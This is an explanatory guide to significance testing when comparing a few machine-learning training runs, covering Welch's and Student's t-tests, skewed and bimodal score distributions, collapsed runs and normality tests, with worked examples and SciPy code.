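The two-sided p-value is below 0.05 exactly when t is further from zero than the critical value c. Since t is the difference divided by SE, this happens exactly when the difference is further from zero than c × SE. That is the margin of the interval, so the interval excludes zero in the same cases. In the DDPG example, the five-run interval includes zero and p is 0.10, while the ten-run interval excludes zero and p is 0.011.

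The equivalence holds only if the test and the interval use the same standard error, the same degrees of freedom and matching levels, such as a 95% interval with a 0.05 threshold. A bootstrap interval can therefore disagree with Welch's p-value. For the five-run DDPG comparison, Colas and colleagues report a bootstrap interval from 795 to 2,692, which excludes zero, while Welch's test finds no significant difference. Welch's more cautious result deserves more trust, because the bootstrap often found nonexistent differences with five runs in their own check.

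The same algebra works for testing whether the true difference could be some nonzero number d, except that we subtract d from the observed difference before dividing by SE. In the five-run comparison, the interval contains both zero and a 3,000-point advantage for weight noise, so the test rejects neither.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

In a two-sided test, a large gap in either direction is evidence against equal means, while in a one-sided test only a gap in a direction chosen beforehand is. The one-sided null hypothesis is that the new method is no better than the old one, and the p-value is the probability in one tail. When the observed difference is in the predicted direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. The critical value is also lower. At the 5% level with 8 degrees of freedom, it is 1.86 instead of 2.31.

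For the five DDPG runs per arm, the one-sided p-value is 0.052, just short of significance at 0.05 even for a researcher who had predicted that weight noise would win. The matching one-sided interval has only a lower limit, about −20 points, which is above zero exactly when the one-sided p-value is below 0.05.

Choosing a one-sided test's direction after looking at the scores doubles the false positive rate from 5% to 10%, because the researcher will always pick the side that the gap is on. A one-sided test also can't show that the new method is significantly worse. The two-sided test is therefore a better default, and a paper that uses the one-sided version should say so. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* says that it uses a one-sided test, and its p-values of 0.0017 and 0.0022 would still be well below 0.05 if doubled for a two-sided test.

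Colas and colleagues define the two-tailed p-value as the probability in one tail only, to be compared with 0.025 instead of 0.05. This is a valid way to run a two-sided test, but it can cause confusion because the p of 0.1 they report for five runs is the usual doubled value. Most software also reports the doubled value, which is meant to be compared with 0.05. Comparing a single tail with 0.05 would make the test one-sided without anyone having predicted a direction.

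### Running the test in Python

The function `ttest_ind` in SciPy runs both tests. It assumes equal variances by default, which gives Student's test, so Welch's test requires the option `equal_var=False`. For the ten invented scores:

```python
from scipy import stats

a = [70, 72, 71, 74, 73]
b = [73, 75, 71, 76, 75]
stats.ttest_ind(a, b, equal_var=False)
```

The result is t = −1.75 and p = 0.12. The t value is negative because the function subtracts the second mean from the first. Adding `alternative='less'` gives the one-sided test of whether the first mean is lower. In recent versions of SciPy, the result also contains the degrees of freedom, and its `confidence_interval()` method returns the 95% interval.

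When a paper gives only means and standard deviations, SciPy's *ttest_ind_from_stats* runs the test from those. This call repeats the five-run DDPG comparison and returns t = −1.85 and p = 0.10:

```python
stats.ttest_ind_from_stats(3523, 1341, 5, 4905, 990, 5, equal_var=False)
```

Welch's test uses standard deviations that divide by n − 1. NumPy's `std` function divides by n unless the user sets `ddof=1`. Dividing by n makes t about 12% too large with five runs per arm and about 22% too large with three. For the two DDPG standard deviations, calculated from the same scores, this mistake would have given a p of about 0.075 instead of 0.10.

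## Unequal variances and the choice between Student's and Welch's test

The statistics language R runs Welch's test by default and SciPy runs Student's, so two people with the same scores can get different p-values. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compares optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, on a small language model with three runs each. NorMuon reached losses of 3.292, 3.305 and 3.304, and a variant called SF-NorMuon reached 3.318, 3.320 and 3.316 (lower is better). Both tests give t = 4.08 for NorMuon's lead, but the p-value is 0.015 with Student's test and 0.04 with Welch's.

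The gap arises because Student's test assumes that the two methods have the same true standard deviation, σ. Under that assumption, the estimate of the spread has 4 degrees of freedom. Welch's formula doesn't assume this, and with sample standard deviations of about 0.007 and 0.002 it gives only 2.3.

### Why two methods rarely have the same spread

Colas and colleagues write that equal variances rarely hold when the two arms are different algorithms. Some methods are less stable across seeds. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) reports that ART, which optimises an image given to the model as input, scored from 68.4% to 83.2% on the ToolMind test over three seeds, while two more conventional methods stayed within 1.6 points. Training data can also affect the variance. In *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), a study of a small Spanish cybersecurity model, the standard deviation on one benchmark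 was 29% of the mean with one pretraining corpus and under 2% with two others. The paper suggests this is because the first corpus was smaller and exposed the model to fewer passages about known software vulnerabilities.

A better method also tends to have a different spread just because its scores are higher. If each run is tested on its own sample of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation due to question sampling is 1.4 points at 75% accuracy but 0.7 points at 95%.

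With only a few runs, though, it is hard to tell which arm is noisier. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, improve the same small language model, with three training seeds each. On a coding benchmark, the standard deviations were 1.68 for Claude Code and 6.88 for Codex, a variance ratio of almost 17. On mathematics, the order reversed, with 5.62 for Claude Code and 0.85 for Codex. With three normally distributed runs per arm and equal true variances, the probability that the larger sample variance is at least x times the smaller is 2/(1 + x). A ratio of 3 or more occurs half the time, and a ratio of 17 or more about 11% of the time.

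In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) ran the algorithms SAC and TD3 on Half-Cheetah 192 times each. TD3's standard deviation was only 15% larger than SAC's. Even with all 384 runs, a test for equal variances would give a p-value of about 0.06, assuming normal scores.

### How pooling goes wrong

Student's test combines the two sample variances into one pooled estimate:

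s_p² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Student's test estimates the squared standard error of the difference as s_p² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where the pooled variance s_p² gives more weight to the arm with more runs. But the true variance of the difference is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, and the arm with fewer runs usually contributes more to it because its variance is divided by a smaller number. If that arm is also the noisier one, s_p² gives it too little weight, and the estimated standard error tends to be too small.

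If one method has five runs with σ = 0.5 and the other has two runs with σ = 2, the true variance of the difference in means is 0.25/5 + 4/2 = 2.05. The pooled variance averages (4 × 0.25 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1, and multiplying by 1/5 + 1/2 gives 0.70, about a third of the true value. If the noisier method has the five runs instead, Student's test overestimates the variance, with an average estimate of 2.28 against a true value of 0.93.

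Student's test uses one pooled variance for both models. When the models have the same number of seeds, the resulting errors in their two variances cancel, so the standard error is right on average and unequal variances affect only the degrees of freedom.

### The Behrens–Fisher problem

When the two true variances are equal, σ cancels from the top and bottom of the t statistic, so the distribution of t depends only on the numbers of runs. When the variances differ, the distribution also depends on their ratio, which is unknown, so no single table of critical values is right for every case. Statisticians call this the Behrens–Fisher problem, after W. U. Behrens, who raised it in 1929, and Ronald Fisher, who took it up in 1935.

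Comparing this t statistic with a fixed t distribution cannot give an exact test. If both arms have the same number of runs, n, an exact test can be made by pairing the runs at random across arms and applying Student's one-sample test to the differences. However, this test has only n − 1 degrees of freedom, and its p-value depends on the random pairing. Welch's test is approximate but avoids both drawbacks.

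The false positive rate can be bounded even when the variance ratio is unknown. For normal scores, the t statistic with separate variances never has heavier tails than a t distribution with the smaller arm's n − 1 degrees of freedom. Using that number of degrees of freedom, which an earlier section described as a hand calculation, therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% whatever the variances are. The same result limits the false positive rate of Student's test when the arms are the same size. In the worst case, where one arm's variance is far larger than the other's, the rate is 14.5% with two runs per arm, 10.9% with three, 8.2% with five and 6.5% with ten.

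### What simulations find with two to five runs

In *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, De Winter (2013) simulated 100,000 experiments for each of several designs, drawing normally distributed scores with equal true means and testing at the 0.05 threshold. The designs with unequal variances used standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, a variance ratio of 16.

| Runs in each arm | Variances | Student's false positive rate | Welch's false positive rate |
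|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Equal | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 and 3 | Equal | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 5 and 5 | Equal | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| 2 and 5 | Equal | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| 3 and 3 | Ratio of 16 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| 2 low-variance, 5 high-variance | Ratio of 16 | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 low-variance, 2 high-variance | Ratio of 16 | 27.1% | 10.4% |

When both arms have the same number of runs and the same variance, Welch's test is too cautious because its formula usually gives too few degrees of freedom. With two runs per arm, the formula gives 1.41 on average instead of the correct 2. The critical value rises so steeply as the degrees of freedom fall below 2 that the test misses many differences that would be significant with the correct value. This problem shrinks quickly as the number of runs grows.

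With three runs per arm and a variance ratio of 16, Student's test has a false positive rate of 8.3% instead of the nominal 5%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the noisier arm, whose variance estimate has only 2 degrees of freedom. The test should use about 2.2 degrees of freedom, which gives a critical value near 3.9, but Student's test uses 4, which gives 2.78. Welch's formula corrects most of the error and brings the false positive rate down to 5.5%.

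The 27.1% reflects the pooling error from the worked example above. The five low-variance runs get most of the weight in the pooled variance, but the two high-variance runs cause most of the variation in the gap between the means, so the t statistic is inflated. If the high-variance arm has five runs and the low-variance arm has two, the pooled standard error is too large and Student's test almost never rejects.

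Welch's 10.4% in the same design has a different cause, since its standard error is built correctly. Two runs sometimes land close together by luck, and no formula can then recover the method's noise from them. Suppose the noisy arm's true standard deviation is 2, but its two runs differ by only 0.3. A gap that small or smaller occurs in about 8% of experiments. The noisy arm then looks quieter than the other, and if the quiet arm's sample standard deviation is 0.5, Welch's formula gives 4.6 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.6, when the appropriate value is about 11. The standard error is also too small, 0.27 instead of 1.43, and roughly six in ten such experiments end in a false positive.

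The same thing happens to a lesser degree with two runs against five when the variances are equal, which explains the 6.3%. The shortcut with 1 degree of freedom would protect against this, but its critical value of 12.71 is so high that the test would almost never detect a real difference.

### Does it matter which arm is noisier?

Which arm has the larger variance matters a great deal in the simulations where the arms have different numbers of seeds. It can't matter when both arms have the same number of seeds, because swapping their labels changes only the sign of t and leaves Welch's degrees of freedom unchanged, so the two-sided p-value is the same.

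Nagananda and Kim, however, conclude that Welch's test is too cautious when one arm is noisier and too lenient when the other is. With ten runs per arm, they put the change from too few false positives to too many at variance ratios of about 0.38 and 1.9. But when both arms have ten runs, ratios of 4 and 1/4 describe the same experiment with the labels exchanged, so the false positive rate must be identical. Their own formula for the exact distribution of t has this symmetry. Their claim rests on 5,000 simulated experiments per setting, which gives each estimated rate a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Deviations of that size around 5% would easily produce such a pattern by chance.

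They also report a false positive rate of up to 7.9%, 58% above the nominal 5%, for ten runs per arm and a ratio of 4. Chance doesn't explain this figure, and the calculation probably contains a mistake. With ten normal runs per arm, the false positive rate of Student's test cannot exceed 6.5%. Welch's test cannot exceed that limit either, because with equal arms it has the same t as Student's test and its critical value is never lower.

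Nagananda and Kim's exact distribution is still useful for working out how any test behaves at a given variance ratio, but using it in place of Welch's test would require knowing the true ratio. They suggest that software could look up exact critical values from the observed standard deviations, but the values are exact only for the true ratio. With three runs per arm, the larger observed variance is at least three times the smaller half the time even when the true variances are equal, so the lookup would be another approximation.

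### The dispute over the default

Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017), in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, argue that equal variances are seldom realistic in psychology, that Welch's test controls false positives better when variances are unequal, and that it loses little power when they are equal. The first two points also apply to training runs, but the third is weaker with only a few seeds. In de Winter's simulations with equal variances and a true difference of two standard deviations, Welch's test detected the difference 37% of the time with three runs per arm, compared with 46% for Student's. With five runs per arm, the rates were 77% and 79%.

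De Winter drew the opposite conclusion in 2013, recommending Student's test for very small samples and generally advising against Welch's. That advice makes sense if the variances are known to be similar, for instance when two arms differ only in a minor setting, but it is hard to defend when comparing two different algorithms, because the variance ratio is unknown.

Newer objections to Welch's test concern groups of unequal size. Curtis (2024), looking for rare genetic variants linked to psoriasis, found that Welch's test gave too many false positives and some extremely low p-values when the data were Poisson-distributed counts and the groups had different sizes. Student's test did much better. Curtis suggested switching to Student's test in a message to R users, *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's* (2024). De Winter (2025) reports a similar excess of false positives for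 skewed data with unequal sample sizes in *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"*.

Neither finding applies when the arms are the same size. Welch's test then rejects only when Student's does, so it cannot have a higher false positive rate, whatever the shape of the scores. Skewed scores can still distort the results of both tests, as a later section explains. In *Same or different?*, Bittmann (2025) ran 75,000 simulations for each of three distributions and found Welch's intervals more accurate on normal data and Student's better on skewed data. However, the groups had 15 to 200 members and were mostly unequal in size.

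De Winter's 2025 paper also argues that two populations are unlikely to have equal means but unequal variances, because whatever changes the spread usually changes the mean too. This argument doesn't depend on sample size. If it is right, a false positive rate computed under that combination describes a situation that hardly ever arises.

This is partly right for training methods, since two different algorithms almost never have exactly the same true mean. But the same error affects the confidence interval whatever the true difference is. Adding a constant to every score in one arm shifts the true difference and the interval by the same amount, so coverage doesn't change. In the design with five quiet runs and two noisy ones, Student's 95% interval contains the true difference only about 73% of the time, whether that difference is 0 or 10 points. Researchers who care about the size of an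 improvement need an interval that works when the spreads differ.

De Winter proposes comparing whole distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Anderson–Darling test instead. Three runs give very little information about the shape of a distribution, and such a test can reject the null hypothesis because one method is more variable, even if its average is no better.

When both methods have the same number of runs, Welch's test is the safer default, though with only two or three runs each it will miss some improvements that Student's test would detect. Anyone who prefers Student's test should commit to it before seeing the scores. With equal numbers of runs, its p-value is never larger than Welch's, so choosing afterwards in practice means choosing Student's whenever it helps. When the numbers of runs differ, the experiment should be designed so that the method suspected of being noisier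 never has fewer runs.

### Why testing the variances first does not help

Delacre and colleagues advise against testing whether the variances are equal, then using Student's test if the result is not significant and Welch's if it is. With small arms, the variance test can miss large differences. The standard version uses the ratio of the two sample variances, and with three runs per arm that ratio must reach 39 to be significant at the 0.05 level, which means one standard deviation is more than six times the other.

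| Runs per arm | Variance ratio needed for significance | Chance of detecting a true ratio of 4 | Chance of detecting a true ratio of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 10% | 29% |
| 5 | 9.6 | 21% | 68% |

The preliminary test would not reject equal variances even at the 17-fold variance ratio on the *ParetoRSI-Gym* coding benchmark. Even with ten runs per arm, it misses a true variance ratio of 4 (a doubled standard deviation) about half the time.

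The preliminary test for equal variances misses a noisy arm mainly when that arm's few runs happen to lie close together. The standard error is also too small in those experiments, so the procedure uses Student's test in the cases where it is most likely to give a false positive.

### Comparing against a single baseline run

Often the other arm has only one run, such as a baseline score copied from an earlier paper. Welch's test cannot be computed, because one score has no sample variance: both the sum of squares and n − 1 are zero. The pooled formula still works. The single run contributes nothing to s_p², which becomes the variance s² of the arm with n runs, with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The difference is significant if it exceeds

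c × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For three runs, c is 4.30 and the required gap is 4.97 s.

| Runs in the other arm | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 s |
| 3 | 5.0 s |
| 5 | 3.0 s |
| 10 | 2.4 s |

Comparing a single baseline score with several runs of a new method tests whether that score could plausibly be one more run of the new method. The test assumes that both methods have the same per-run standard deviation, which can't be checked with only one baseline score. With three runs of the new method, the false positive rate is 14% instead of 5% if the baseline's true standard deviation is twice as large, and 34% if it is four times as large.

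The calculation also assumes that the baseline is an ordinary run, scored the same way on the same questions. A published score may be the best of several runs, which makes a real improvement harder to detect, or it may come from a less carefully tuned version, which makes a false improvement more likely.

Sometimes the baseline is the model before training, rather than a training run of a competing method. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the starting model scored 65.03 on the coding benchmark, and three runs of Claude Code's training averaged 70.50 with s = 1.68. If the question is whether this training improves this model, the starting score is a fixed number with no seed variance. Student's one-sample test then requires a gap of 2.48 s, or 4.2 points, for significance, and the observed 5.5 points gives p = 0.03. If 65.03 were the score of a single run of a competing training method, the required gap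 would be 8.3 points and p would be 0.11.

Welch's test needs only the mean, standard deviation and number of runs from an earlier paper. If the paper reports only a mean over a known number of runs, the pooled method still applies, with 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ under the square root. Against three new runs, averaging the baseline over five runs instead of one lowers the required gap from 5.0 s to 3.1 s, but the test still assumes that the baseline has the same standard deviation as the new runs. Retraining the baseline three times removes that assumption, and the required gap falls to about 2.3 s if the two arms turn out equally noisy.

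## When training outcomes are not normally distributed

Welch's test assumes that the scores in each arm are normally distributed, but scores from training runs may not be. Most runs of a method may reach similar scores while a few do much worse, or the scores may cluster around two separate values. How much this affects the test depends mainly on whether the two arms' distributions have the same shape.

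### Measured shapes of final scores

Skewness and excess kurtosis measure departures from a normal distribution, for which both are zero. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, in units of the standard deviation, and it is negative when the long tail is on the low side. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same deviation, minus 3, and it is positive when extreme scores are more common than under a normal distribution.

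Knopov and Shvai calculated them for 1,000 small image classifiers trained with the same settings but different seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They did the same for 25 of the MultiBERTs runs on three language tasks. RTE and MNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 is the sentiment task from an earlier section.

| Runs | Mean accuracy | Per-run standard deviation | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
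|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 seeds | 48.7% | 1.4 points | −1.80 | 5.40 |
| RTE, 25 seeds | 62.8% | 6.1 points | −0.83 | 0.24 |
| SST-2, 25 seeds | 92.0% | 0.5 points | −0.43 | 0.14 |
| MNLI, 25 seeds | 84.3% | 0.2 points | 0.38 | −0.33 |

Scores on the three language tasks look roughly normal, but the image classifiers' scores do not. The classifiers' worst run is 8 points below the median, or about six standard deviations. The worst of 1,000 normally distributed scores would typically be a little over three standard deviations below the mean.

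In a larger, older study of the same image data, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a better network with 10,000 seeds. The scores had one narrow peak, with a mean of 90.02%, a standard deviation of 0.23 points and extremes of 89.01% and 90.83%. The lowest score is 4.4 standard deviations below the mean and the highest is 3.5 above, close to what 10,000 draws from a normal distribution would give. The long lower tail in the other collection therefore comes from its network and training recipe, not from the benchmark. Picard's ImageNet runs varied even less, but they all started from the same pretrained weights, so training from scratch would probably vary more.

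Final scores in reinforcement learning can be bimodal, with two peaks. Colas and colleagues plotted the final scores of the 42 DDPG runs they used to check Welch's test, and the histogram seemed to be bimodal.

Fine-tuned language models can do the same. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, fine-tuned five older language models with 100 seeds per model and task, and found that some score distributions were much closer to normal than others. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, BART had a mean accuracy of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.109, which is hard to explain without two peaks. About 59% of the answers are "yes", so a model that always answers yes scores 0.59. If half of the runs got stuck there and the other half reached 0.81, the mean would be 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.11, and hardly any run would score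 near the mean. The same split roughly reproduces BART's reported precision, recall and F1 score, which combines the two. On the same task, T5 had a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of only 0.016. Yuan and Zobel did not tune the settings for each model, and with better settings fewer BART runs might have got stuck.

Some measures vary more than others across the same training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning (2025)* fine-tuned models with three seeds each and scored them for human-like cognitive biases. Some seeds produced bias scores near zero, and others produced much higher scores. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, varied a little less.

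Recent pretraining studies have too few runs to show a shape, but they do show that the spread depends on the measure:

- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters five times. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, had a standard deviation of 0.008. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order gave nearly as much variation as changing both.
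- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) pretrained models with 1.3 billion parameters from eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even with the data order fixed, but the sentence-completion test HellaSwag was relatively stable.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) first trained models on artificial bracket sequences, with three seeds. The gain in average benchmark score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On the grammar test BLiMP, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so even its direction depended on the seed.

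### Why the t-test often survives

If two methods have the same skewed distribution of scores and each gets n runs, the skews cancel in the difference between their sample means. This difference is distributed symmetrically around zero, because swapping the methods' labels only changes its sign.

De Winter tested this with a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Its skewness was 5.70, about three times as extreme as that of the image classifiers. With three runs per arm and equal true means, the false positive rate was 3.4% for Student's test and 2.0% for Welch's, both below the intended 5%. These rates barely changed when de Winter varied the skewness.

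The rates are low because an extreme score inflates the standard deviation of that method's scores. Suppose that method A's runs score 80.0, 80.2 and 80.4, and method B's score 81.0, 81.1 and 81.2. B leads by 0.9 points on average, and Welch's test gives t = 7.0, p = 0.006 and a confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.3 points. If B's last score were 84.0 instead of 81.2, its lead would double to 1.8 points, but its standard deviation would rise from 0.1 to 1.7. The t statistic would fall to 1.85, p would rise to 0.20, and the interval would run from −2.3 to 6.0 points.

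B did better in the second case, but the evidence for it became weaker. Raising the outlying score further would not help. If all but one of the n runs in an arm tie, and the last is a distance d above them, the arm's mean rises by d/n. Its variance s² is d²/n, so the standard error of the mean is also d/n. As d grows, the other arm's variance and the rest of the difference in means become negligible, and t approaches 1 for any n. With three runs per arm, p then approaches 0.42.

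This protects against false positives, because one lucky run in a long tail almost never makes a difference significant. It also hides real improvements. The interval is still a fair summary, since we can't tell from three runs whether a score like 84.0 occurs in one run out of three or one out of a hundred. Deleting the 84.0 to make the p-value small again would mean choosing runs by their scores. A rank-based test would give the same result for both versions of the example, because every B run beats every A run in both, but these tests have their own problems with three runs, which a later section covers.

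In De Winter's simulations with three runs per arm, Welch's test also detected a true difference of one standard deviation more often with lognormal scores (30% of the time) than with normal ones (12%). Most lognormal samples miss the long tail, so their scores lie close together and a modest difference is easier to detect. At six standard deviations, the test detected the difference less often with lognormal scores (94.5%) than with normal ones (99.4%), because an occasional extreme score obscures even a large difference.

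### Where it fails

The cancellation needs both arms to have the same shape, the same spread and the same number of runs. If the arms have skewness γ₁ and γ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the difference between one run from each has skewness

(γ₁σ₁³ − γ₂σ₂³) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)^(3/2)

The skewness of the difference between two single runs, one from each method, is (γ₁σ₁³ − γ₂σ₂³)/(σ₁² + σ₂²)^(3/2), where γ is a method's skewness and σ is its standard deviation. For the difference between two means of n runs, this is divided by √n. Because the standard deviations are cubed, the noisier method counts for much more. If two methods are equally skewed but one has twice the standard deviation, the numerator is proportional to γ(1 − 8), and about 63% of the original skewness remains before the division by √n. If only the noisier method is skewed, 72% remains. A one-sample test compares one method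 with a fixed number, so there is no second method whose skewness could offset the first's.

In 2019, Colas and colleagues simulated several such cases using a normal distribution, a lognormal one and a bimodal one made of two equal bell curves. They adjusted each distribution to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and for some comparisons they doubled the second arm's standard deviation. They then drew equal-sized arms with the same true mean, ran each test at the 0.05 threshold at least 1,000 times, and counted the rejections. The table compares their results with de Winter's.

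| Comparison | Skewness left over | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical lognormal arms | None | 3.4% (Student's), 2.0% (Welch's) with 3 runs |
| Two lognormal arms, one with twice the standard deviation | 63% | About 7%, even with 50 runs |
| Normal arm against a lognormal arm with twice the standard deviation | 72% | About 10%, even with large arms |
| One lognormal arm against a fixed number | 100% | 15.3% with 3 runs, 13.9% with 15 |

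The false positive rate rises with the leftover skewness. The two rates from Colas and colleagues apply to both t-tests, although Welch's rate was always a little lower than Student's. Adding runs lowers the rate only slowly, because the leftover skewness shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The one-sample test fails because most small samples contain no score from the long tail. Their mean then lies on the side of the true mean away from the tail, and their scores are close together, so s is too small. Both errors push t away from zero. This affects anyone who compares a few fine-tuned runs with the single fixed score of the model before training. The 15.3% comes from a very skewed distribution, and the effect would be smaller with less skew.

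Colas and colleagues then used real scores from 192 runs each of SAC and TD3. They shifted both sets to the same centre and drew small samples from each. The only increase in false positives they report was a small one for a rank-based test. Neither set seems skewed enough to make the t-test unreliable. The 10% in their simulations therefore shows what can happen, but the real runs suggest that ordinary algorithms may cause less trouble.

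In the random splits of the 42 DDPG runs, Welch's test gave slightly too many false positives when the arms were small, which Colas and colleagues attributed to the two peaks. In their 2019 simulations, bimodal scores also raised the false positive rate when arms had fewer than ten runs. This happens partly because the runs in two small arms can fall in different peaks by luck. With two equally likely peaks, the chance that all of A's runs fall in one and all of B's in the other is 1 in 8 with two runs per arm, 1 in 32 with three and 1 in 512 with five. When that happens, the gap between the arms looks large and the scatter within each looks small. All the splits reuse the same 42 runs, so their false positive rate describes those runs better than it describes DDPG in general.

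Knopov and Shvai ran a similar experiment with the 1,000 image classifiers. They drew two arms of 2 to 50 runs, added a known shift to one, and counted how often a procedure built from two one-sided Welch tests wrongly declared the shift smaller than it was. This error rate never exceeded 5.5%, despite the distribution's long lower tail. Both arms came from the same collection, so the result is evidence only for the favourable case where their distributions have the same shape.

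Colas and colleagues advise a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, which is a sensible precaution against a false positive rate that has risen from 5% to 7% or 10%. The stricter threshold reduces power, since the critical value with three equally noisy runs per arm rises from 2.78 to 4.60, and it does little about rare failures.

### Runs that collapse

Some methods occasionally fail in training, for example when the loss diverges or the model gives every question the same answer. If 10% of a method's runs fail this way, the chance that none of three runs fails is 0.9³, or 73%. The chance is 59% with five runs and 35% with ten.

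Welch's t-test can find a significant difference in the wrong direction when a few seeds miss a rare failure. Suppose that method A always scores about 78, and method B scores about 80 but collapses to 20 in one run out of ten. Apart from the collapses, both have a standard deviation of 0.5. B's true mean is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74, which is 4 points below A's.

In 73% of experiments with three runs per arm, no B run collapses and B appears to lead by 2 points, or four standard deviations. De Winter's simulations with normally distributed scores show that Welch's test detects a gap of that size 88% of the time, so B comes out significantly better in about 64% of experiments. With five runs per arm, B still comes out significantly better in 59%. If one B run collapses, its score inflates B's standard deviation so much that the difference is not significant. With three runs, A comes out significantly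 better only if all three B runs collapse, which happens in one experiment in a thousand.

No calculation can recover a failure that isn't in the data, so the problem is not with Welch's formulas. Knopov and Shvai also warn about this in tests of equal performance. If failures are rare, five runs per method often contain none, and the test can wrongly indicate that two methods are equivalent. Long tails cause a milder version of the problem. A sample of ten of their image classifiers includes none from the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time.

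The mean may also be the wrong quantity to compare. A team that can spot a collapsed run early and restart it cares about the score of successful runs and how many extra runs the restarts require, which is about 11% if one in ten collapses. A team that can train only once cares about the risk of a collapse. Neither team learns what it needs from the average of 74. Similarly, BART's mean accuracy on BoolQ is higher than T5's, but if half of its runs did get stuck at 0.59, those runs were worse than nearly every T5 run.

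The clearest report gives the failure rate and the scores of successful runs separately, for example "1 of 10 runs collapsed, and the other nine averaged 80.1". The researcher has to define a collapse before seeing the results, such as accuracy no better than always giving the most common answer, and apply the same definition to both methods. Otherwise, any disappointing run could be labeled a collapse. A t-test on the successful runs then compares only the runs that did not collapse, which the report should state.

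A few runs without a failure are weak evidence that a method is reliable. If three out of three runs succeed, a true failure rate of up to 63% is still compatible with the data at the 95% level. The limit is 45% after five out of five and 26% after ten out of ten. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% takes 29 runs without a failure.

### Why a normality test says almost nothing

Testing the scores for normality to decide whether to use a t-test is useless with three to five runs, though it is often recommended. The popular Shapiro–Wilk test compares the spacing of the sorted scores with the spacing expected under a normal distribution. With three scores, its result depends only on the gap between the middle score and its nearest neighbour as a fraction of the full range, and it rejects normality at the 0.05 threshold only if that fraction is below about 3%.

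The scores 81.0, 81.1 and 84.0 from the outlier example pass the Shapiro-Wilk normality test, with p = 0.056. The three Greek fine-tuning runs of Kirouane and Petrocheilos, at 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, fail with p = 0.044 because two of them happen to be 0.2 points apart. If the best run had scored 76.5, they would have passed. Neither result is useful evidence of how such runs behave in general.

Calculating the skewness directly is no better, because the skewness of n scores cannot exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1), which is 0.71 for three runs and 1.5 for five. A sample needs at least seven runs to reach the skewness of 1.80 found in the image classifiers.

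Zygmont (2023), in *Managing the Assumption of Normality within the General Linear Model*, measured how many observations normality tests need by running 18 of them on samples of 8 to 120 from 18 non-normal distributions, 10,000 times each. One distribution had a skewness of −1.81 and a kurtosis of 5.42, almost the same as for the image classifiers. The best test needed 30 observations to detect its non-normality 80% of the time. A mildly skewed distribution took more than 90, while a strongly two-peaked one took only 12. In general, Zygmont found that the tests were of very limited use below about 35 observations.

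These numbers also weaken the evidence that the MultiBERTs runs are normally distributed. Knopov and Shvai found no significant departure from normality in 25 runs per task, but a test on only 25 runs would often miss even a shape like the image classifiers'. The skewness of −0.83 on RTE is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, which is at least suggestive of non-normality.

Zygmont advises against using a normality test to choose between a t-test and another method, because the normality test has little power and the two-step procedure can raise the false positive rate. Instead, a researcher can run several kinds of test, report them all and investigate any disagreement. This is reasonable with twenty or more runs, but three runs provide so little data that agreement between the tests means little, and reporting only the most favourable result makes a false positive more likely. Earlier runs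 of the same method, or of a similar one on the same benchmark, are a better guide to the shape of the distribution than any test on the new scores.

### Plotting the runs and choosing a scale

With ten or fewer runs per arm, a plot can show every score as a dot, and a table can list them all. Either would reveal a collapsed run, an unusually good run, or two clusters of scores, none of which are visible in a summary like "82.0 ± 1.7". For learning curves, Colas and colleagues recommend drawing every run's curve alongside the mean when there are fewer than about ten runs.

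The scale of measurement also affects the shape of the distribution. Language-model results are often reported as a loss or as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The choice hardly matters when runs differ little. A standard deviation of 0.008 in the loss, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, is a spread of 0.8% in perplexity, and over such a narrow range perplexity is almost a linear function of the loss. But if some runs have a loss of 2 and others of 3, their perplexities are 7.4 and 20.1, and the exponential stretches the upper tail. The loss is then the safer scale for a t-test. Either scale may still fail to measure what matters, and *Physics of Language Models* warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable guide to a model's abilities.

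Accuracy near 100% has a similar problem, because scores can fall a long way but can't rise much. Suppose model A's three runs score 96, 98 and 99%, and model B's score 99, 99.5 and 99.75%. Welch's test on these accuracies gives p = 0.18. The error rates are 4, 2 and 1% for A and 1, 0.5 and 0.25% for B. On a logarithmic scale, each model's error rates are symmetric around their mean and both models have the same spread. Welch's test on the logarithms gives p = 0.07.

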